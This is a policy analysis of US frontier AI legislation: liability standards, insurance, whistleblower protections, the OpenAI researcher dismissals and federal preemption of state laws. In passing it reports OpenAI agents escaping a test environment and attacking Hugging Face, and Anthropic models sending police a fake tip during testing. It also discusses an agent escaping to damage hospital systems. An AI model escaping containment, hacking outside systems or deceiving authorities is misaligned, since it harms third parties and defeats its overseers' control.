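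A duty like this would also keep up with the technology. If every other developer started using a better way of isolating agents, a company that ignored it would probably be careless, even though Congress had never considered the method. But a company may not learn what the duty requires until somebody accuses it of a breach. Drivers and doctors have thousands of earlier cases to guide them, while AI developers have very few. The Secretary could publish guidance, but would have to answer many of the same technical questions as when writing a detailed rule.

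A duty to deal only with *known* risks, as Rozen's first headline put it, could also discourage developers from looking for new ones. Government auditors who did their own tests would reduce that problem. Neither Reuters report mentioned a penalty for breaching the duty or whether victims could sue under it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a broader duty in March. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), her discussion draft would require developers and the businesses that deploy their models to prevent foreseeable harm, not just catastrophes.

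### How people can already sue

Someone who sues a company for negligence normally has to show that it owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused their injury. Product liability concerns the product more than the conduct of the people who made it. A maker can be liable if a safer design was practical, if it failed to warn of a danger, or if the product had a manufacturing defect. For a manufacturing defect, the victim usually doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

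Product liability rules come mostly from state law, and it isn't settled whether AI is a product. Courts have often treated software as a service or as speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent decisions that depart from this approach, including one that let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide.

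Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists grounds for suing that include defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it.

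The bill is better suited to harm from a chatbot than to an accident in a laboratory. OpenAI hadn't sold anyone the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a court might decide that OpenAI hadn't deployed them. Hugging Face would then have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. One concern is that startups could face lawsuits as well as large developers, because the text on congress.wiki defines a covered product simply as an artificial intelligence system, with no compute threshold. A startup may have to settle a weak claim that a large developer can afford to fight for years.

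### Reckless, careless or merely responsible?

Two newer proposals deal with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026. Hawley wants developers held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill provides for civil and criminal liability when agents hack into computers, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

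On October 7, Representative Trahan published a draft of her CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, which American courts already apply to people who use explosives or keep wild animals.

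The standard decides who wins many cases. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers:

| Why the agent escaped | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found | Developer doesn't pay | Developer doesn't pay | Developer pays |
| An engineer forgot a routine check | Developer probably doesn't pay | Developer pays | Developer pays |
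| Managers ignored a clear warning | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a standard based on it would excuse a developer that was merely careless. Hawley's description of his bill may make it sound weaker than it is. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make a developer liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, which sounds more like negligence.

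Strict liability has a particular advantage for AI because a hospital would not have to prove that OpenAI or Anthropic tested a model badly. That is hard to prove, since the evidence is inside the company and experts disagree about what good testing is. The developer would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought of. But it would pay for some accidents it could not have prevented, and it might respond by withholding useful models or refusing to release open weights. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, nevertheless recommended strict liability for developers at Hawley's Senate hearing on September 30.

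Hawley and Murphy's criminal provisions address a different gap. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which may be lacking when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

### Why does the administration like liability?

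Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Relying on liability fits the administration's wider preference for self-regulation, since companies can choose their own precautions and don't need advance approval for their models.

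But existing law may not make the creators liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful a developer must be or on who pays when an agent does damage. Both the company that built the model and the business that instructed it influence what it does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her that the law had not settled how to divide responsibility between them. If the administration wants to rely on liability, it has a good reason to support a bill specifying how to divide it.

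On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the administration's new task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It didn't say what would happen to companies that failed to do so, and no federal AI statute requires such disclosure.

### When the damage is more than the company is worth

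Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of doing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

But the company can't lose more than it has. Even if the victims won every case, its expected loss would be only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

If a $2 billion safeguard would remove the risk entirely, it would be well worth the money for the public, but the company would be spending $2 billion to save itself $1 billion. Its shareholders can lose their investment, but they normally don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Raising the damage from $500 billion to $5 trillion wouldn't change this calculation, because either amount would bankrupt the company.

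This problem is less serious for Google, whose parent company could pay a far larger judgment than a separate AI company. All the leading developers have plenty to lose from accidents that do millions or a few billion dollars in damage. Liability could therefore be useful against everyday hacking and fraud but weak against the catastrophes that most frontier bills address, and it would be useless against human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

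Victims also have to prove causation. If a terrorist used advice from a model to make a biological weapon, the victims' families would need to show that the attack probably wouldn't have succeeded without it. The terrorist might have used several models, as well as textbooks, and the developers would hold the best records. A court might decide that the terrorist's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the deaths. If the families could win only 40% of the time, the developer's expected loss in the example would fall from $1 billion to $400 million.

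Causation was easier to establish after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had kept its agents' records and let outsiders read many of them. Rules requiring developers to keep such records and report incidents would help victims in court, so liability partly depends on the kind of regulation it might replace.

Lawsuits also tend to come too late. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent a disaster. A private person usually must have suffered an injury, or face a specific and imminent threat of one, to sue in federal court. A state has more freedom, and California, in its suit against OpenAI, is seeking an order that would change how the company tests models.

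### Could insurance or punitive damages fix this?

Congress could require developers to buy insurance, as states do for drivers. In the example above, an insurer that sold the developer $20 billion of coverage would expect to pay out 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million, and would charge at least that much. If the developer halved the risk, the fair price would fall by $100 million. The developer would benefit from safety immediately, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's work.

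Even with insurance, the developer's $100 billion and the insurer's $20 billion would cover less than a quarter of the $500 billion loss. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. And one model could injure thousands of their customers on the same day.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty. Since 1957, Congress has required reactor operators to buy private insurance, and it later made them share the cost of a large accident. Together these now cover about $16 billion, after which the industry's liability ends. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ten times that amount. The United States also licenses and inspects reactors, rather than relying on insurance alone to keep them safe.

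Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, can make up for cases in which victims fail to win. If an accident does $200 million in damage and only one in four such cases succeeds, a developer expects to pay $50 million. If courts award a total of four times the damage in the cases that succeed, the expected payment rises to $200 million. But this doesn't help once the award exceeds what the company can pay.

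Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an escaped agent causes $10 million in damage, and the same failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion. A court could add 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million to the award. The developer would pay for the risk it had created before a catastrophe left it unable to pay, and other developers would see what a similar failure could cost them.

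The idea is clever, but judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The award would also be 50 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. States also commonly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a merely careless developer might not have to pay them.

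### What would protect employees who speak up?

A Commerce Secretary enforcing a duty of care, or a hospital suing a developer, needs to know what happened inside the company, and employees often know first. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law had offered him little help.

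The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections usually apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only people who report that someone has broken the law. These laws leave out much of what worries AI researchers. Suppose an employee had noticed in June that OpenAI's agents could probably escape their test environment. Running a badly isolated test may not have been illegal, so the employee could have lost their job for warning the government, without any clear protection.

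Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect an AI employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. The employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades, so courts already know how to apply it.

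In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, which matters because developers hire many outside testers.

California's SB 53 is narrower because it protects warnings about lawful conduct only if the danger comes from what the statute defines as a catastrophic risk. The protection also applies mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed unguarded model weights might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

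In Congress, the Obernolte-Trahan bills offer whistleblowers less protection than Grassley's bill. GAAIA would protect only employees who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considers this nearly redundant, because California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects them. Trahan's office told him it might fix the problem, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the system it would create.

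Companies reasonably worry that whistleblower protection could be too broad. An employee who sends a newspaper details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Grassley's standard reduces this risk by excluding vague or minor complaints, and a government office can receive secrets more safely than a reporter can.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

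The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the July attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

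Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders can't tell which account fits without seeing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated others who did the same. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence against self-regulation, but he is not neutral, because he helps AI whistleblowers professionally.

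A whistleblower law would at least let a neutral party decide whether a dismissal was retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A similar rule would require OpenAI to produce its evidence of a breach of trust and explain why the breach justified dismissal.

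*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain OpenAI's pause on a new model until independent oversight existed.

Even Grassley's bill might not have given the researchers a claim if they lost their jobs over what they told METR. It would protect warnings to the government and complaints inside the company, but METR is a private nonprofit. Congress could fix this by also protecting employees who speak to an approved outside evaluator, such as the IVOs that the FRONTIER Act would license.

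## Should federal law override state AI laws?

A federal whistleblower law could work alongside state ones, as federal and state whistleblower laws do for securities fraud. For most other rules on frontier AI, supporters of a federal law have faced the condition that it displace at least some state law. The main proposals differ in how much state law they would displace and whether they would replace it with any federal rules.

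### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a section on AI. The section's original wording would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (Hung, 2026). It spared laws that apply to everyone. Bullock points out that it would have replaced the laws it blocked with essentially nothing.

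Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But Senate rules limit such a bill to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money: states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Senator Blackburn, who worried about state protections for children and musicians, briefly agreed with him on a five-year version, then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

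The vote was less decisive than it looks. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and Republican leaders soon looked for another bill to put it in.

### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws settled on the annual defense authorization bill as the way to pass it. News of the plan broke on November 17, 2025, and Trump backed it on social media the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). A November 26 letter from the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, told the leaders of both parties that its signers strongly opposed putting a moratorium in the bill.

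Republican leaders dropped the plan to use the defense bill to block state AI laws in early December. Thune called it "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. He suggested a compromise might let states keep regulating some areas of AI.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal money. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress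 for a national standard.

The order criticized one state law by name, a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature soon replaced the law with what Bullock describes as less onerous, more business-friendly requirements. The administration could fairly count that as a success, but because the case was about discrimination, even a victory in court would have left open whether a frontier safety law like California's SB 53 is constitutional.

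The interstate commerce argument would be hard to win against SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A majority refused to strike down a state law merely because it changed how companies elsewhere did business. SB 53 also treats California companies the same as out-of-state companies, and most of the companies it covers are in California. Opponents therefore need Congress to override state AI laws.

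### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendation, a framework with seven priorities, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a minimally burdensome national standard.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House would bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could also decide where companies may build data centers and how their own police and schools use AI.

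That line leaves frontier safety to the federal government. A state could punish someone who used a model to commit fraud, but it couldn't tell the developer how to test the model. The recommendation came when the administration still paid little attention to catastrophic risk, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

Senator Blackburn's discussion draft from the same month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace those laws with federal duties.

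### The June draft and California's AB 2013

GAAIA, the Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026, adopted the White House's distinction between development and use. It would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and laws on "post-deployment activities".

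California's AB 2013 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state law regulates AI development. The law requires any company that offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a high-level summary of its training data. California could argue that this doesn't regulate development, because a company can train on any data it likes and must publish the summary only when it offers the system to the public. The company could reply that the law singles out AI developers, that the summary is entirely about training, and that it can't write one without keeping records while it trains.

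One of the draft's sponsors, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, agreed with the company. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists AB 2013 among the laws that GAAIA would preempt, along with part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Bullock also thinks AB 2013 would almost certainly be preempted. If requiring developers to publish a summary counts as regulating development, the clause covers much more than laws on how developers build their models.

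Bullock expects courts to read the clause this way, although no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He places it between two phrases that courts know. "Relating to" is very broad and would cover any state law with a connection to AI. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on junk email, is narrow and covers only laws that name the forbidden subject in their text. He thinks judges would therefore look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded.

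His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law stops states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and argued that this was a rule about sales. The Court disagreed, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. If it had accepted California's argument, a state could have imposed any rule it wanted on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

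The same reasoning could apply to state laws that appear to regulate the use of AI. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates training rather than deployment. Bullock isn't sure whether laws of this kind, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, would survive. He is more confident that the draft would override parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

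Some lawyers were less alarmed. *A View from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stressed that the draft would preempt only laws that target model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that it could preempt the three state frontier laws. Bullock writes that if the draft clearly preempted nothing more, most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral.

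Trahan's office defended overriding AB 2013 by saying that the law has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers have to comply along with the largest companies. That complaint is reasonable, but GAAIA would have removed small developers' duty to publish training-data summaries without replacing it, and those summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Trahan's office said GAAIA would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, meaning that similar duties would apply nationally and state attorneys general could help enforce those duties. Roll Call observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, California could no longer enforce or strengthen its own law.

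The three-year limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject. If GAAIA had become law on January 1, 2027, its block on state laws would have ended on January 1, 2030. According to Roll Call, CAISI's authority would also have ended after three years. If Congress had done nothing, the federal program would have lost its regulator just as the states regained their powers. SB 53 would still have been law, so California could presumably have started enforcing it again, but without the experience it would have gained in those three years.

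### The July bill has a narrower clause and no time limit

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. Some news reports in September said the bill had the June draft's three-year clause, but the text before the U.S. House of Representatives contains neither that phrase nor any time limit.

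AB 2013 would survive this clause, because the summary of training data it requires isn't a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Texas law and state chatbot laws for children should survive too. California's suit against OpenAI would also survive, because it relies on general laws.

SB 53 is a harder case because of the word "new". It could have at least three meanings:

- A duty is new if a state creates it after the federal law passes. SB 53 would then survive as it is, but California couldn't add to it.
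- A duty is new if it goes beyond the federal one. California could then keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that match the FRONTIER Act, and a developer might owe both governments a penalty for the same failure.
- A duty is new if it adds to what general law already requires of any company. Most of SB 53 would then fall.

Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, which supports the third meaning. The bill forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as to adopt them. But a judge starts with the text, and "new" is an odd word for duties in force since January 2026. Congress could settle this by deleting "new" or naming the state laws it wants to displace.

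Even under the third meaning, parts of SB 53 would remain. California could keep its whistleblower protection, which isn't a rule about public disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. This matters because the FRONTIER Act has no such protection. SB 53 also requires a large developer to *follow* its safety framework. Section 9 covers duties to disclose a framework but doesn't clearly cover a duty to follow one. California might therefore still be able to fine a developer for not following its framework, even if it could no longer make the developer publish it.

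The same gap could let states go further than the sponsors seem to expect. A state law requiring developers to isolate their test environments, or forbidding the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, wouldn't clearly fall within any of the three areas. The first version of New York's RAISE Act banned the release of such models, but the legislature later removed the ban. A developer could still argue that either kind of law conflicted with the federal system as a whole, since courts sometimes strike down state laws that obstruct a federal one even where Congress hasn't expressly preempted them. The developer might not win, and the uncertainty would defeat some of the purpose of a national standard.

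The clause applies to more people and companies than the federal rules that go with it. The FRONTIER Act's duties apply only above the 10²⁶ compute threshold, but Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a laboratory used a more efficient method to train a very dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the federal duties wouldn't apply to it, and no state could require it to report an incident.

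State rules could also lapse before their federal replacements take effect. Section 9 has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027 and a court adopted the third meaning of "new", California's framework rule would stop applying that day and the federal one would start on January 1, 2028. The Under Secretary would have until June 30, 2027 to set up the channel for reporting incidents. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

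### A federal floor

Trahan's November revisions and the SAFE AI Act would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, so all of SB 53 would remain in force. A developer with 15 days to report an incident to California would still have to meet a shorter federal deadline, and could satisfy both governments by reporting within it. If New York later required a report within 24 hours, the developer would have to meet that deadline too.

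The table compares what would happen to SB 53 under each approach. California passed the law after the moratorium had failed, so the first row is hypothetical.

| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long | What would survive of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce laws regulating AI models or systems | 10 years | Almost nothing |
| GAAIA (June draft) | Specifically regulate model development | 3 years | Probably whistleblower protection, and perhaps reports of incidents after release |
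| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Impose "new" duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | No limit | Whistleblower protection, perhaps the duty to follow a framework, and possibly everything |
| Trahan's November revisions | Excuse developers from the federal minimum | No limit needed | Everything |
| SAFE AI Act | Excuse developers from the federal minimum | No limit needed | Everything |

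The Senate's September draft isn't in the table because the negotiators never published its wording.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption most often complain that state laws impose conflicting duties. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. So far the three state laws largely match, and the large companies they cover can handle the extra paperwork.

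The complaint will become more serious if more states act. If 20 states each required an annual audit under their own rules for choosing auditors, a developer might need 20 auditors to examine one framework. States could also impose conflicting duties. One state might require a company to publish test results that another requires it to keep secret for security reasons.

A better argument is that a developer offers the same model everywhere and can't sensibly train a separate version for a single state. If one large state required a precaution during training, the whole country would get a model built that way, although most Americans couldn't vote for that state's legislature. Some would welcome the extra safety, and others might lose a useful model or wait longer for it. Congress is a more natural place to make a decision that affects everyone.

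California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53. The law overrides any rule that a city or county adopts after 2024 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's legislators evidently didn't want San Francisco and Los Angeles to regulate the same companies differently.

The federal government also has abilities that states lack. It can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, use the national laboratories, and negotiate with other countries. But much of this advantage is still unrealized. CAISI has an annual appropriation of $15 million, according to Trahan's office, and GAAIA would have authorized $100 million. A law that overrode state laws without paying for federal staff would end working state programs before the federal government was ready to replace them.

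### The case for leaving states free to act

Three states passed frontier safety laws in less than a year, while Congress passed none. Speed matters because a model can go from failing a hacking test to passing it within weeks. Bullock's main objection to GAAIA was that it would block laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and legislators may accept rules that seemed extreme in 2026. He fears that a federal ceiling would fix policy at its 2026 level indefinitely, because federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower than GAAIA's, but it never expires, so in that respect this worry applies to it more strongly.

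States also try out ideas that Congress can copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have made little progress, while more modest ones that follow the industry's own practices have become law. Obernolte and Trahan borrowed from the California and Illinois laws, and they would have had much less to copy if a federal ceiling had existed in 2025.

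State AI laws are imperfect experiments because their effects cross state borders. If California's rules made developers slower or safer, that would affect people in Texas too, so comparing the two states wouldn't show whether the rules worked. States can still learn practical things, such as whether companies publish useful frameworks and how many incidents they report.

The strongest reason to be cautious about a ceiling is that the federal standard might be weak. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that standard to the Under Secretary, and Congress can set deadlines but can't make officials do the work well. New York could respond to weak federal rules by writing better ones if those rules were a floor, but under a ceiling it could only ask Congress to change the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should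 protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake".

On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress asking it to remove preemption from GAAIA, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). State legislators have an obvious interest in keeping their own power, but the number of Republicans who signed is notable because they had little partisan reason to oppose a policy that Trump supports.

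### What would each side accept?

Both sides have changed their positions since the moratorium. Obernolte supported it in 2025, when Congress would have given the public almost nothing in exchange, and a year later he sponsored audits and penalties for the largest developers. Trahan, who had favored more oversight, accepted broad preemption in June and then helped narrow it in July.

Many critics of GAAIA would accept what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides a state rule only if it replaces it with a strong federal rule on the same subject. He thinks replacing the state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting with good federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. It supported the July bill after the sponsors limited the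 clause to the risks the bill addresses, according to *ICYMI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

Illinois has already written this kind of exchange into its law, and would accept a federal standard with comparable audits in place of its own. The FRONTIER Act might meet that condition for the largest developers. The White House's March recommendation would let Congress preserve state laws on children, fraud and consumer protection, so the two sides agree on much outside frontier safety.

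The main disagreement is over whether states may exceed a federal standard on catastrophic risk. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would satisfy nearly everyone who signed the June 16 letter, but it would give companies little relief from multiple state laws. It would also deny Obernolte the preemption he mainly sought. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sponsor a bill that preempted state law. A federal ceiling, which states could not exceed, would give companies one set of rules, but states would have to trust federal officials to write those rules, which don't exist yet.

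Congress has sometimes chosen a middle course between overriding state laws and leaving them alone. Under the Clean Air Act, only California can set its own emission standards for new cars, and it needs federal permission. Other states can follow either the federal standard or California's, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could similarly let one state exceed the federal standard for frontier AI and let others copy it. This arrangement depends on continued federal support, however. In 2025 Congress and Trump canceled California's permission for several of its vehicle rules, and California sued.

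A simpler compromise would be to make the ceiling conditional. State laws would stay in force until the Under Secretary issued the federal rules and licensed enough verifiers. This would meet AVERI's objection. Congress could also write the law so that states automatically regained their powers if the department missed its deadlines or stopped enforcing the law. Companies that want a single national standard would then have a reason to push the federal government to run it properly.

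## Why has Congress not passed a bill?

Congress has not voted on any compromise of this kind. By early December 2026, none of the main frontier safety bills had passed, although members of both parties had sponsored them and several members had called the problem urgent. The attempts stalled at different points, so no single cause is likely to explain them all.

### The reception of the June draft

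Trahan was under attack for GAAIA's three-year block on state laws even before she and Obernolte released the text on June 4. The same day, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democrats had set up to develop AI policy, said it couldn't support the draft. The commission, led by Representatives Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The second remark did more damage because sponsors publish a discussion draft so that others will negotiate over it, and Trahan's own colleagues had declined to negotiate over this one.

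Obernolte and Trahan offered the industry relief from state laws in exchange for federal oversight. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, opposed the preemption clause, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Some companies complained about the audits.

Lieu, who is also vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, said a few days later that the commission had spoken only for itself. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said "you have to build a consensus" first. The commission planned to give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, its own framework by the end of the year, for use "when Democrats are in control next year". That plan gave some Democrats a reason, five months before the election, to wait for a better bill.

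Obernolte had trouble with his party's leaders too. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, rather than to Obernolte for AI legislation. Scalise supported preemption but didn't say which state laws it should cover or for how long.

The sponsors answered many of these complaints in July with the FRONTIER Act, which had a narrower preemption clause. By September, Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. But in the middle of that month, Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have enough support to advance.

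### The Senate talks

The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar looked more promising. As majority leader, Thune largely decides what the Senate votes on, and Cruz decides what the Commerce Committee marks up. Aides said their bill built on an earlier AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead". Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to a law that year, but senators disagreed about how far it should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on social media on September 9.

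Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not part of the talks, according to Roll Call. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On September 15 she told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people". Leaving her out may have made it easier for the three negotiators to agree on a text, but it also meant that the Democrat best placed to win over the committee's other Democrats had no stake in the result.

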